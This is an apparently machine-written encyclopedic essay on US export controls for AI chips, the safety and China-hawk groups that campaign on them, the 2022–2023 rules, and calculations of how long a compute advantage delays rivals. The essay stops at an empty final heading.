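# Safety advocates' campaigns on AI chip export controls and compute security

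## AI chips, export controls and the groups that campaign on them

US export controls on AI chips require companies to get a government licence before sending the most powerful AI processors to China and certain other countries. Since about 2020, research and advocacy groups whose main concern is severe harm from advanced AI have campaigned to tighten these controls. They have also asked for measures the rules did not originally contain, such as chips that report their location and better protection for the data centres that house them. Many of their allies are lawmakers and think tanks motivated instead by wanting the United States to confront China. The campaigns' chief opponent has been Nvidia, the leading designer of the chips. By early December 2026, members of Congress from both parties were trying to attach chip measures to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual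 defence bill, which often includes other legislation because it passes every year.

### The chips and the firms behind them

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple calculations at once. Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs are good; running the finished model is called inference. Both consist mostly of multiplying big tables of numbers, which can be divided among many chips. One chip would take far too long to do all the work, so developers connect thousands into a cluster, where each does a share and exchanges results with the others over fast links. People in the field call this computing power "compute". Colossus, the cluster of Elon Musk's company xAI, contained 150,000 H100 chips, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 newer GB200s in June 2025, as the Institute for Progress reported in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025).

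Very few companies can supply such chips, and none can produce them alone. Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD design them, using specialised software from three firms with headquarters in the United States. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures Nvidia's designs with machines from a handful of toolmakers, including ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022), by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes these parts of the supply chain as chokepoints. It adds CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI programmers rely on and that makes switching to another company's chips expensive. Fubon Securities estimated that Nvidia then had about 95 percent of AI chip sales in China. By August 2026, Nvidia put its revenue from Chinese data centres at close to zero, according to a Reuters report in the Hong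 Kong newspaper The Standard.

US regulators rank chips mainly by total processing performance, or TPP, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market, performs 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 148 trillion on 16-bit numbers, according to the Architects' Tech Alliance's *Analysis of Nvidia's China-Specific Cut-Down GPUs*. Both give a TPP of 2,368, so a chip does not score higher just because it runs faster on less precise numbers.

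| Chip | What it is | TPP | Multiple of the H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Weakened "Hopper" chip for China | 2,368 | 1 |
| H100 | Hopper chip of 2022 | 15,840 | 6.7 |
| H200 | Hopper chip of 2024, with more and faster memory | 15,840 | 6.7 |
| B30A | Weakened "Blackwell" chip proposed for China | over 28,000 | over 12 |

The H200 figure comes from *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*. The Institute for Progress notes that the H100 has the same processing performance, so it shares that figure. The B30A never went on sale in China because the Trump administration refused to allow it in November 2025. Its row uses an estimate from the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*. The full-strength Blackwell chips rank higher than the B30A.

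TPP matters most for training. Inference is usually limited by how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory, and there the H20 comes much closer to the H200, at 4.0 terabytes a second against 4.8. Buyers can also build a strong cluster from weaker chips by installing more of them. The Institute for Progress, which was arguing against sales of the H200, estimated that Chinese developers could use H200s to match a top American training cluster for about 50 percent more money. That estimate assumes 8-bit arithmetic. If developers learn to train with 4-bit arithmetic, which Blackwell chips support and Hopper chips such as the H200 do not, the H200's value for money would fall to a fifth of Blackwell's, according to the institute's figures.

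### How an export control works

The legal basis for the controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which Congress passed as part of that year's defence bill. It lets the president regulate exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, keeps a Commerce Control List of goods and technologies, and whether an exporter needs a licence depends on what the item is, why it is on the list and where it is going (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, 2026). BIS also chairs a process that includes the Departments of Defense, State and Energy (Congressional Research Service, 2021).

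A licence requirement can be a formality or a ban, depending on the review policy that BIS attaches to it. When BIS first restricted the strongest AI chips for China in October 2022, it applied a "presumption of denial", which means an applicant should expect a refusal. In January 2026 its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and comparable chips to "case-by-case" review, which gives an applicant a real chance of approval. The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, which includes the H200 but excludes the B30A. Exporters must certify, among other things, that shipments of a chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of the number shipped to American users, and an independent US laboratory must test samples of every shipment.

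BIS made that change without a vote in Congress and without seeking public comment first, since ECRA exempts such rules from the usual procedure. This largely explains why campaigners want statutes, because an agency can loosen a rule as quickly as it tightened it. The arrangement also included a 25 percent charge, which the administration collected as an import tariff when the chips passed through the United States for testing. ECRA forbids fees "in connection with" licence applications. The Congressional Research Service considered it debatable whether the tariff breaks that ban, and found no court decision interpreting the ban.

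Chip designers can get around performance thresholds by making chips that fall below them. The 2022 rule covered chips that combined high processing power with very fast links to other chips, so Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower links. BIS closed that gap in 2023 by basing its limits on total processing performance and performance density, roughly the processing power per unit of chip area. Nvidia then produced the H20, which fell under the new limits. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) lists the whole sequence.

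BIS also restricts exports by buyer rather than by product, through the Entity List. The list names foreign companies and people that BIS considers a threat to US security or foreign policy, and exporters need a licence to supply them. It covers only those it names. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, was on the list when it sold its Honor business to a government consortium in 2020, but BIS never listed Honor, which resumed dealing with American suppliers. In September 2025 BIS tried to address this by extending controls to any firm at least half owned by listed companies, but it later suspended the rule, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). BIS added no one to the list in the first half of 2026.

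Agencies also disagree about which companies to list. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies had wanted to list Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under scrutiny over possible diversion of Nvidia chips, but the Commerce Department had not (The Business Times, *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*, 2026). Megaspeed says it complies with the rules.

US export law also reaches chips made abroad, which matters because the chips are made in Taiwan. Under the foreign direct product rule, an AI chip that a Taiwanese factory makes and ships straight to a Chinese customer is still subject to US export law if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if the factory itself, or an essential machine inside it, is such a product. BIS sets out these tests in *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*. Whether a chip that meets them needs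 a licence depends on the item, the destination and the buyer. CSIS judged in 2022 that no advanced chip factory anywhere could do without American equipment, so in practice the tests cover nearly every advanced chip.

BIS also enforces the rule outside the chip trade. Bosch, the German engineering group, agreed in June 2026 to pay a $36 million penalty for sending Huawei about $72 million worth of foreign-made sensors and car software without a licence, as BIS announced in *Robert Bosch GmbH (Bosch) To Pay $36 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026).

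### What the campaigns ask for

Advocates seek four kinds of measures. The most familiar kind limits sales, by keeping the best chips out of China and making it harder for a future administration to allow them in. One example is the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to the export rules.

Limits on chipmaking tools instead target China's ability to make its own chips. CSIS reasoned in 2022 that if Washington blocks only chip sales, Chinese customers will spend the money that used to go to Nvidia on chips from its Chinese competitors, which can use it to catch up. Denying those competitors the machines, spare parts and visiting engineers that a modern factory needs is meant to prevent this. Doing so requires cooperation from the Dutch and Japanese governments, and the Match Act is an attempt to press them for it.

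Tracking is meant to address diversion, the movement of legally sold chips to buyers who are not allowed to have them. The usual proposal is location verification, any method of checking that an exported chip is where its owner says it is. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to verify locations and report suspected diversion to the government. Nvidia made a partial concession on 30 November 2026, when it said it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use Nvidia's tracking technology.

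A Chinese company that cannot buy an AI chip can rent one in a Malaysian data centre and use it over the internet. The Institute for Progress has estimated that such arrangements could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026, a figure Singh cites in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over this kind of remote access.

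On 16 November 2026, BIS used powers it already claims to release a rule requiring a licence for chips bound for any data centre worldwide that gives a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million TPP. TechCrunch calculated that this equals about 750 H100s or H200s, a figure The Vanguard USA repeats in *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Companies from Russia, Iran, North Korea and other states under US arms embargoes face the same limit. The rule can also apply to chips already in place if a data centre changes how it uses them, as the National Law Review points out in *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US companies that report their shipments.

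### Who campaigns, and under what name

Not all safety organizations, meaning groups whose main concern is severe harm from advanced AI, use the word "safety." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the San Francisco research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, does. But when it endorsed the Chip Security Act, it cited smuggling, Chinese missile simulations and the surveillance of Uyghurs, not the dangers of AI systems themselves.

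Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), led by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, describes itself as a nonprofit for policy advocacy "in the public interest", with a focus on emerging technologies. This description, from MacKenzie's press release *ARI Urges Commerce to Restrict H20 Chip Exports*, does not include the word "safety". The Alliance for Secure AI, which is led by a Republican strategist and warns the public about advanced AI, chose "secure" for its name.

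Of the think tanks, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) has the concerns closest to those of the safety organizations, but it presents its work as AI policy and national security. The Institute for Progress (IFP) is a Washington group that promotes faster scientific and technological progress, which is nearly the opposite of what "safety" suggests. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) works on defence and foreign policy, and RAND is a large research organization with long ties to the US military. CNAS and RAND both publish research on AI risks without calling themselves safety organizations.

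Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls itself an AI safety company and has publicly supported chip controls. It also has a commercial interest in them, because looser controls would give its Chinese competitors more compute.

Two groups allied with the safety advocates do not claim that label themselves. American Compass is a conservative think tank that argues for industrial policy and against economic dependence on China. The House China committee, formally the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, investigates that subject for Congress under its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar.

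On the other side, the Semiconductor Industry Association represents American chip companies, and Nvidia mostly represents itself. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in December 2025 that he supported export control. But he also said that restrictions had not slowed China and that Nvidia should offer the Chinese market "the most competitive chips we can", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025).

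By late 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was in a weaker position than a year earlier. He resigned on 12 November after reports of affairs, one of them with a Chinese business executive who, US officials say, had contact with a Chinese spy agency. The board reinstated him eleven days later, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). On 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics", according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), from the public radio station KIOS. Three days before the hearing, Nvidia had signalled that it was open to supporting government limits on chip exports to US adversaries.

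## 2018–2022: From research on computing power to the first chip controls

Researchers had the idea of governing AI through its hardware before politicians took it up. In 2018 the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University centre that studied threats to human survival, published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* with OpenAI and other partners. Most of the report was about how criminals and governments could misuse AI, but it also suggested that governments might monitor the inputs to AI, including hardware, much as they already monitor nuclear material. Hardware is the easiest of those inputs to monitor because advanced chips are physical objects that only a few factories can make, whereas people can copy code and data in seconds.

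In 2020 chips began to look even more important. Dario Amodei and colleagues, several of whom later founded Anthropic, published a paper on "scaling laws", the finding that AI models improve at a predictable rate as developers train them with more computing power. OpenAI's GPT-3, released that May, seemed to confirm it. Ben Buchanan, who then studied cyber operations at Georgetown University, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that this evidence convinced him computing power would decide which countries led in AI. That summer he argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should focus on computing power instead of data.

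If Buchanan was right, a country that could withhold chips could also slow a rival's progress in AI. He concedes that he could not have proved this in 2021.

### A new think tank at Georgetown

Buchanan was by then a fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that Georgetown had opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy was close to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Many of them regard advanced AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity.

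Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* gives the reasons for the grant. The funder expected governments to intervene increasingly in AI and thought they could do a lot of harm if poorly advised. It worried in particular that national security officials cared too much about technological superiority. Being ahead does nothing to prevent accidents, and pursuing superiority single-mindedly may make accidents and arms races more likely. Open Philanthropy also worried that, with its grant, CSET might draw attention to AI and security and so bring on regulation too early.

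CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency and worked at the Oxford institute. Its director of strategy, Helen Toner, came from Open Philanthropy and had been an affiliate of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI. So CSET had close ties to the people who worried about catastrophe from AI, but its audience was the national security establishment, from which it also hired. Open Philanthropy remained the main funder, and CSET reported that a later grant brought its total funding for 2019 to 2025 above $100 million.

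In 2020 Buchanan and two CSET colleagues, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan, helped write reports urging the United States and its allies to tighten control over the flow of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Wire China. Much of CSET's advice concerned the equipment. Matheny told the House Budget Committee in September 2020 that the allies should jointly restrict the machines needed to make advanced chips. The reasoning was that China could not easily build such machines because it lacked the expertise and relied on American-made components. Companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands supplied about 90 percent of the machines.

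In testimony to the Senate in March 2021, Khan called for export controls so that democracies would lead in advanced chips. He also wanted the United States to look for ways to work with China, to build confidence and avoid a race to the bottom on safety.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, reached similar conclusions. Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. In a 2021 report, the commission recommended export controls on China and said the United States should stay at least two generations ahead in the most advanced microelectronics.

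Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China that CSET and the commission were the two most influential institutions outside government working on such policies. But they were not really independent, since Matheny served on the commission while he ran CSET.

### Inside the Biden administration

Matheny, Chhabra, Khan and Buchanan joined the Biden administration in 2021, as did Chris McGuire, who had led research at the commission. Matheny coordinated technology policy from a post shared between the National Security Council (NSC) and the White House science office. Chhabra became the NSC's senior director for technology and national security, and Khan worked there as a director. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said in ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan* that he had created their directorate.

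The incoming officials already had instructions to work on controls for chipmaking equipment, some of them since the transition. They then extended the plan to AI chips. By the summer of 2021 they had a strategy paper, which the NSC's top committee approved, according to a history by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) based on interviews with 33 former Biden officials. They had an initial plan for the controls by the end of the year, but the administration did not publish the rule until October 2022.

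Disagreement inside the government caused much of the delay. The Treasury, under Janet Yellen, wanted to keep China dependent on American technology for longer. Its officials expected China to catch up whatever Washington did, but thought that cutting off American chips would speed the growth of China's own industry and leave the United States with less leverage in any later negotiation over AI. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo leaned the same way. The NSC, the Pentagon and the State and Energy departments wanted stricter controls. NSC officials replied that President Xi Jinping was already trying to replace American technology, so continued sales would help China's military without keeping China dependent.

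That argument depends mainly on whether China could make competitive chips within a few years. If it could, the United States would lose its leverage through the controls and gain little time. Biden took the NSC's side, although he told his staff to "use a scalpel" and keep the controls narrow. Nvidia and other chipmakers lobbied hard against any restriction. A former Commerce official told The Wire China that Nvidia "wanted no line to be drawn" and might have had more say over where the line was drawn if it had accepted one.

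The administration also spent months asking Japan and the Netherlands to impose matching limits on their toolmakers, without success. Meanwhile Nvidia was preparing to mass-produce the H100, and officials wanted the rule in place before Chinese companies could buy it.

In August 2022 House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and China responded with military exercises, firing missiles over and around the island. One official told the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace that this "enabled us to pull the trigger". Another former official told The Wire China that the controls were not a response to the exercises, which had only made the need for them clearer. Both accounts fit the timing, since Biden had approved the controls months before Pelosi's trip. On 26 August the government privately told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H100 and its predecessor, the A100, to China.

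### The rule of 7 October 2022

Six weeks later, BIS published the full rule, which set numerical thresholds for AI chips and for Chinese factories that might try to make advanced chips.

| What the rule targeted | Threshold |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 300 trillion operations a second or more, and links to other chips of 600 gigabytes a second or more |
| Factories making logic chips, which do calculations | 16/14 nanometres or below, with three-dimensional transistors |
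| Factories making DRAM, or short-term memory | 18 nanometres or below |
| Factories making NAND, or long-term storage | 128 layers or more |

The restriction applied only to chips that met both conditions in the first row. BIS wanted to restrict the chips that companies connect in data centres to train large models, and those chips need fast links. A powerful games console chip does not need them, so China could still buy it.

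The rule applied to every buyer in China, including an American company running a data centre there. Earlier policy had tried to separate military customers from civilian ones, but CSIS describes a case in which this failed. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best Xeon processors to China's National University of Defense Technology, which builds military supercomputers. The university kept building supercomputers with the banned chips, which shell companies bought on its behalf. China also has an official policy of "military-civil fusion", which lets the armed forces draw on commercial technology. The Biden administration concluded that it could keep the chips from the Chinese military only by ending all sales to China.

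The limits on chipmaking were severe on their own. Generations of manufacturing technology are named in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer technology. At around 16 or 14 nanometres, the industry had moved from flat transistors to "finFETs", which stand up from the surface of the chip so that more of them fit. China's leading manufacturer, SMIC, had reached mass production at 14 nanometres only in 2022, eight years after Intel. BIS was trying to stop China at that level and to push SMIC back from it. SMIC's 14-nanometre factory lost access even to some older American equipment.

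Americans also needed a licence to help Chinese factories above these thresholds, for example by repairing a machine already installed. Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, expected this provision to do an outsized share of the damage, because the machines often break down and losing support would affect production lines already running. Wolf had overseen export controls at the Commerce Department under Obama and joined CSET as a fellow in 2022.

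The rule also restricted American components for any Chinese company trying to build its own chipmaking machines. It blocked foreign-made goods produced with American technology if they were going into a Chinese supercomputer or to any of 28 organizations that had supplied computing to China's military.

The rule also had gaps that its supporters could see at the time. Rasser and Wolf warned that Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASM International in the Netherlands could design substitutes for the restricted American tools within months. Japanese and Dutch engineers could keep repairing machines in China if they did not work for American companies. The Japanese and Dutch governments agreed in January 2023 to impose controls too, but theirs remained looser than the American ones. The rule also left Chinese companies free to rent computing power from data centres abroad.

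Rasser and Wolf also responded to the objection that the United States might have had more leverage if it had waited until China needed the chips more, since the computing power behind the largest AI models was doubling about every ten months. They answered that nobody could forecast China's progress well enough to pick the best moment. AI researchers were also looking for methods that need less computing power, which might reduce the leverage if they succeeded.

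BIS said it wanted to limit China's ability to speed up its military decisions, "commit human rights abuses" and make advanced military systems, including weapons of mass destruction. None of these aims concerned AI escaping human control.

The rule also put a new doctrine into practice. CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) explains that Washington had previously blocked technology that China was likely to use for military purposes, or whose sale would make the United States lose its edge in commercial technology with military applications. In a speech on 16 September 2022, which ChinaTalk reproduces in part, Sullivan said that staying "only a couple of generations ahead" was no longer enough for certain basic technologies such as advanced chips, and that the United States now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". This went beyond the two-generation lead that the commission had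 set as a goal only a year earlier.

The Carnegie history gives the technical reason for the change. China could make up for having older chips by connecting more of them, if it was willing to pay for the extra hardware and electricity. Officials assumed it would be, so a fixed lead in chip quality would not guarantee a lead in total computing power. This inference was reasonable, but it set no limit on the controls, because a government that wants the largest possible lead can always find a reason to tighten them again.

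The policy was also close to what Open Philanthropy had warned against when it funded CSET. It had hoped that better advice would make Washington less fixated on superiority, but three years later, people who had joined the government from CSET were helping to make superiority an explicit goal. They may have thought an American lead was the safer outcome, as many people worried about AI risk do, but that argument was not part of the policy's public justification.

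### Nvidia's redesigned chips and the revision of October 2023

BIS took a year to close the gap that let Nvidia sell the A800 and H800, which had slower chip-to-chip links, in China. Officials argued in private for months over how powerful a chip China should be allowed to buy. The Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia sell something "basically equivalent" to the A800, a person familiar with the debate told The Wire China, but the White House and the three other agencies involved refused.

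In its revision of 17 October 2023, BIS replaced the test of link speed with limits on total performance and performance density. Without the density limit, a company could split one powerful processor into several small ones that each fall below the limit on total performance. BIS also looked at whether the maker had designed or marketed a chip for data centres. The new tests covered the A800 and H800, along with some powerful gaming chips and some weaker data centre chips. BIS also extended the controls to the overseas facilities of companies headquartered in China, so a Chinese firm could no longer avoid them by having chips delivered to a subsidiary abroad.

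Buchanan has said that with hindsight he would have used the density measure in 2022 and moved sooner to restrict high-bandwidth memory, the very fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. BIS did not limit sales of this memory to China until December 2024. Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, but China's share of its total sales fell from 21 to 13 percent because its sales elsewhere grew even faster.

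### How much artificial general intelligence had to do with it

Former officials give different accounts of how far the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI) drove the 2022 rule. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Biden officials told Carnegie that the restrictions were an essential tool for winning the race to AGI, which they expected to transform economies, politics and war. The NSC's technology team assumed that AI's abilities would grow exponentially with computing power. On that assumption, a modest early restriction would make a very large difference later, and imposing one quickly was worth offending China.

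Buchanan, who worked on the rule, says the chip controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". He points out that the government justified them by what the chips could already do, such as simulating nuclear weapons and helping to break codes. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, McGuire says some of his colleagues were certain that the scaling laws would hold, while he thought it very possible but not guaranteed. They all thought the controls were worth having either way.

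These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Buchanan describes what was enough to justify the controls, while the officials in the Carnegie history describe what they hoped to gain. Someone could easily believe that the rule made sense on ordinary military grounds and still care about it mostly because of AGI.

All three accounts are vulnerable to hindsight. The officials gave them in 2025 and 2026, after events had made an early bet on AI look wise, so they had good reason to remember having been sure of it. Carnegie cautions that its interviewees may have flattered themselves. Their statements in 2022 were more ordinary. In his September speech, Sullivan listed computing alongside biotechnology and clean energy as "force multipliers" for the rest of the technology sector.

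The first Trump administration's campaign against Huawei is also evidence that Washington did not need a theory of AGI to cut off a Chinese company's chips. In 2019 it put Huawei on the Entity List, but this had little effect because suppliers argued that goods shipped from outside the United States were not American exports. In 2020 the administration closed that gap with the foreign direct product rule, which stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips. It also added SMIC to the Entity List and pressed the Netherlands to keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China.

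McGuire says the Biden team used that legal device to restrict certain chips for a whole country instead of all chips for one company. (The administration had already used it against Russia in February 2022, while still preparing the China rule. Two people familiar with the matter told The Wire China that Sullivan had asked at a Christmas party in 2021 why the United States would not do to Russia what it was planning to do to China.) Hostility to Chinese technology companies and the legal means of acting on it therefore both existed before anyone from CSET reached the White House.

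Even so, the Huawei precedent does not explain why the Biden administration chose AI chips, or why it acted a month before ChatGPT brought AI to general attention. The best available explanation is the officials' faith in computing power. I think calling the rule an AGI policy would overstate the evidence, since the Pentagon had its own worries about the Chinese military and the rule would have appealed to China hawks anyway. The officials who spoke to Carnegie also described AGI as something China might achieve first. Open Philanthropy had funded CSET because of a different fear, that AI might cause a disaster whoever built it.

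### What effective altruists made of the rule

Effective altruists were surprised by how far the rule went, and those who discussed it online in October 2022 disagreed about whether it made a catastrophe more or less likely. Only a handful of people took part, so their views don't show what the whole movement thought. But they raised most of the points that safety advocates argued over for the next four years.

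One participant estimated that losing Nvidia's chips would set Chinese AI back by a few years. He counted that as a gain for safety, because OpenAI and DeepMind at least professed concern about extreme risks and he knew of no major Chinese group that did. He weighed this gain against a loss of American influence. As long as China depended on American chips, the United States could in principle threaten to withhold them unless Chinese developers accepted safety standards. It gave up that threat by cutting off the chips in 2022, before there were any standards to demand. He reasoned that people who expect dangerous AI soon should care more about the delay, while those who expect it later should care more about the influence.

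Some worried that the controls might make a conflict over Taiwan more likely, because countries that trade less in critical goods have less to lose by fighting. The evidence that trade keeps the peace is mixed, however. There was also an argument that the controls could reduce the risk of war by postponing the moment when a rising power overtakes an established one, which may be the most dangerous time. Others feared that the dispute would damage cooperation on pandemics and climate change, or that China would see the rule as proof of an arms race and spend more on AI.

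Some people also questioned the claim that American developers would be more careful. One asked what evidence there was that the Chinese government cared less about extreme risks than the American one, and whether Washington was better placed than Beijing to regulate its AI companies. Another cited principles that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published in 2019, which called for research on the risks of superintelligence and for countries to avoid a "malicious AI race".

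## 2023–2024: Why safety organizations took up chip controls

The October 2022 rule was unusual for people who worried about advanced AI because it was already in force and limited an input every large model needs. Over the next two years, a number of them decided to defend it and ask for more. Some did so to keep China behind, some to make AI developers easier to regulate, and some with a future treaty with China in mind. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave several of these reasons in essays and interviews from late 2024 onwards.

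### Chips as something a government can count

The most general argument for chip controls is that chips give governments a practical way to enforce almost any rule about AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave the fullest version. Its 19 authors included researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the University of Cambridge, as well as Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. The paper starts from Buchanan's observation that AI depends on data, algorithms and computing power, and asks which of these a government could control.

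They settle on computing power because of four properties of AI chips:

- **Detectable:** Large-scale training often takes thousands of chips in one data centre, drawing a lot of electricity, so it is hard to hide.
- **Excludable:** A supplier can refuse to hand over a physical object.
- **Quantifiable:** Officials can measure computing power, so a rule can contain a number.
- **Concentrated supply:** A rule has to bind only the few firms that design and make the chips.

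Sastry and colleagues describe how governments could use computing power to regulate AI. Governments could require cloud companies to report large training runs, or keep an international registry of AI chips. They could limit the links between chips so that buyers cannot connect enough of them to train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. They could also design hardware so that a risky training run needs the consent of several parties. Sastry and colleagues disagreed among themselves about which of these measures were desirable, and the paper prescribes none of them.

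This argument supports export controls on China only indirectly, since someone who accepts every step could just as well want to start by monitoring data centres in Virginia. But it gave people concerned about AI in general, rather than China in particular, a reason to care who has the chips.

The argument's weakest point is its assumption that dangerous AI will keep needing a lot of chips. Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less hardware. If the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today will take about 370 in three years. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei answers that companies use such savings to build better models, so the best models keep needing more chips. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to require millions of them.

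That is a good answer if the danger always comes from the most advanced model. It does not help if a fixed level of capability is dangerous, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, because models at that level get cheaper every year. Sastry and colleagues accept that computing rules will miss some small, specialised systems, and give military AI as an example. They also warn that badly designed rules could invade privacy, concentrate power and drive countries to build separate supply chains.

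### A lead that could be spent on safety

Safety advocates had warned for years that a race would make developers careless, so their support for a policy meant to keep America ahead needed explaining. In early 2025 the host of ChinaTalk asked Amodei about this. He replied that a race is worst when the two sides are level, because neither can slow down without falling behind. If the United States were two years ahead, he said, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe and still be ahead.

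A country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Amodei thought some of both would be necessary, but speeding up leaves less time to be careful. Export controls widen the gap without reducing that time. He said the plan "may be futile". A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he still described denying chips to autocracies as a way to give democracies a buffer they can "spend" on building AI more carefully.

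The plan will work only if the controls produce a lead, China can't steal it, the leader slows down, and the extra time makes AI safer.

Theft is a serious problem because a spy can copy a trained model even if nobody can copy the chips it runs on. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) points out that China could erase much of an American lead overnight by stealing models. It could also use distillation, training a new model on the outputs of a better one. He writes that American developers were not on course to secure themselves against a foreign state and would probably need help to do so.

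Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that slowing down in 2023 made little sense because the models were too primitive to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. By September 2026, he thought another year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On that view, the lead that the controls created in 2023 was useful mainly if it lasted until researchers could use the extra time to reduce the risk.

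### How much time a chip shortage buys

Scott Alexander, a blogger sympathetic to the safety movement, estimates in the Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that a tenfold advantage in compute amounts to a lead of one to two years. A short calculation gives a similar answer.

Suppose the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold each year, and Chinese developers have a tenth as much compute as American ones. Chinese runs will reach today's American size once they have grown tenfold, which takes ln 10 / ln 5 ≈ 1.43 years, or about 17 months.

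But algorithms also improve. Suppose better methods triple what developers get from the same compute each year, and these methods spread to both countries. The effective size of a training run then grows 15-fold a year, and the delay falls to ln 10 / ln 15 = 0.85 years, or about 10 months. China's shortage is as large as before, but making up a tenfold difference takes less time.

The table shows the same calculation for four other estimates of the American advantage. Three, which Alexander cites, come from the Institute for Progress's projections of how much compute each country would add in 2026. The fourth is Parrack's estimate of a leading American company's advantage over a Chinese counterpart.

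| American advantage in compute | Basis | Delay from compute alone | Delay with shared algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 times | New compute in 2026, no smuggling | 26 months | 15 months |
| 10 times | New compute in 2026, smuggling at the usual rate | 17 months | 10 months |
| 3.5 times | One leading company against another | 9 months | 6 months |
| 2 times | New compute in 2026, with direct sales of a top chip to China | 5 months | 3 months |

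The company comparison may be the most relevant, because American companies compete and do not pool their chips to train a single model. Six months is also close to the research lead of a few months that Parrack thinks the United States really has.

Both growth rates are assumptions, and they may be too low. In January 2025 Amodei guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, up from the 1.68-fold that his team had estimated for algorithms alone in 2020. Using a fourfold rate instead of threefold would shorten the 10 months to about nine, but his guess includes better hardware, so combining it with growth in compute counts some progress twice. He later wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, because AI now helps to build its successors. If developers made the same progress in half the time, the 10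 months would become five.

Amodei's two-year lead looks very optimistic given these numbers. Such a lead would require a 25-fold advantage if only compute mattered, and a 225-fold advantage with shared algorithmic progress. No estimate in the table comes close to 225-fold.

On the other hand, the safety laws that campaigners had won by 2025 required hardly any lead. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly require large developers to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic risks and report what they find. Alexander estimates that this adds about 1 percent to the cost of training a model, and that the next round of demands might add perhaps another 1 percent. By the same calculation, losing 2 percent of its compute would set a developer back by less than three days. A lead of many months is useful only to a country that plans to slow down much more.

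Parrack suggests measuring the advantage in research speed instead. He estimates that a company with 3.5 times the compute could do research about 1.9 times as fast, since some work cannot be split among more machines. The United States could therefore match China's pace with part of its compute and use the rest for safety and security. This makes slowing down look more feasible, but the argument also depends on the chip gap lasting.

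### Developers under one law

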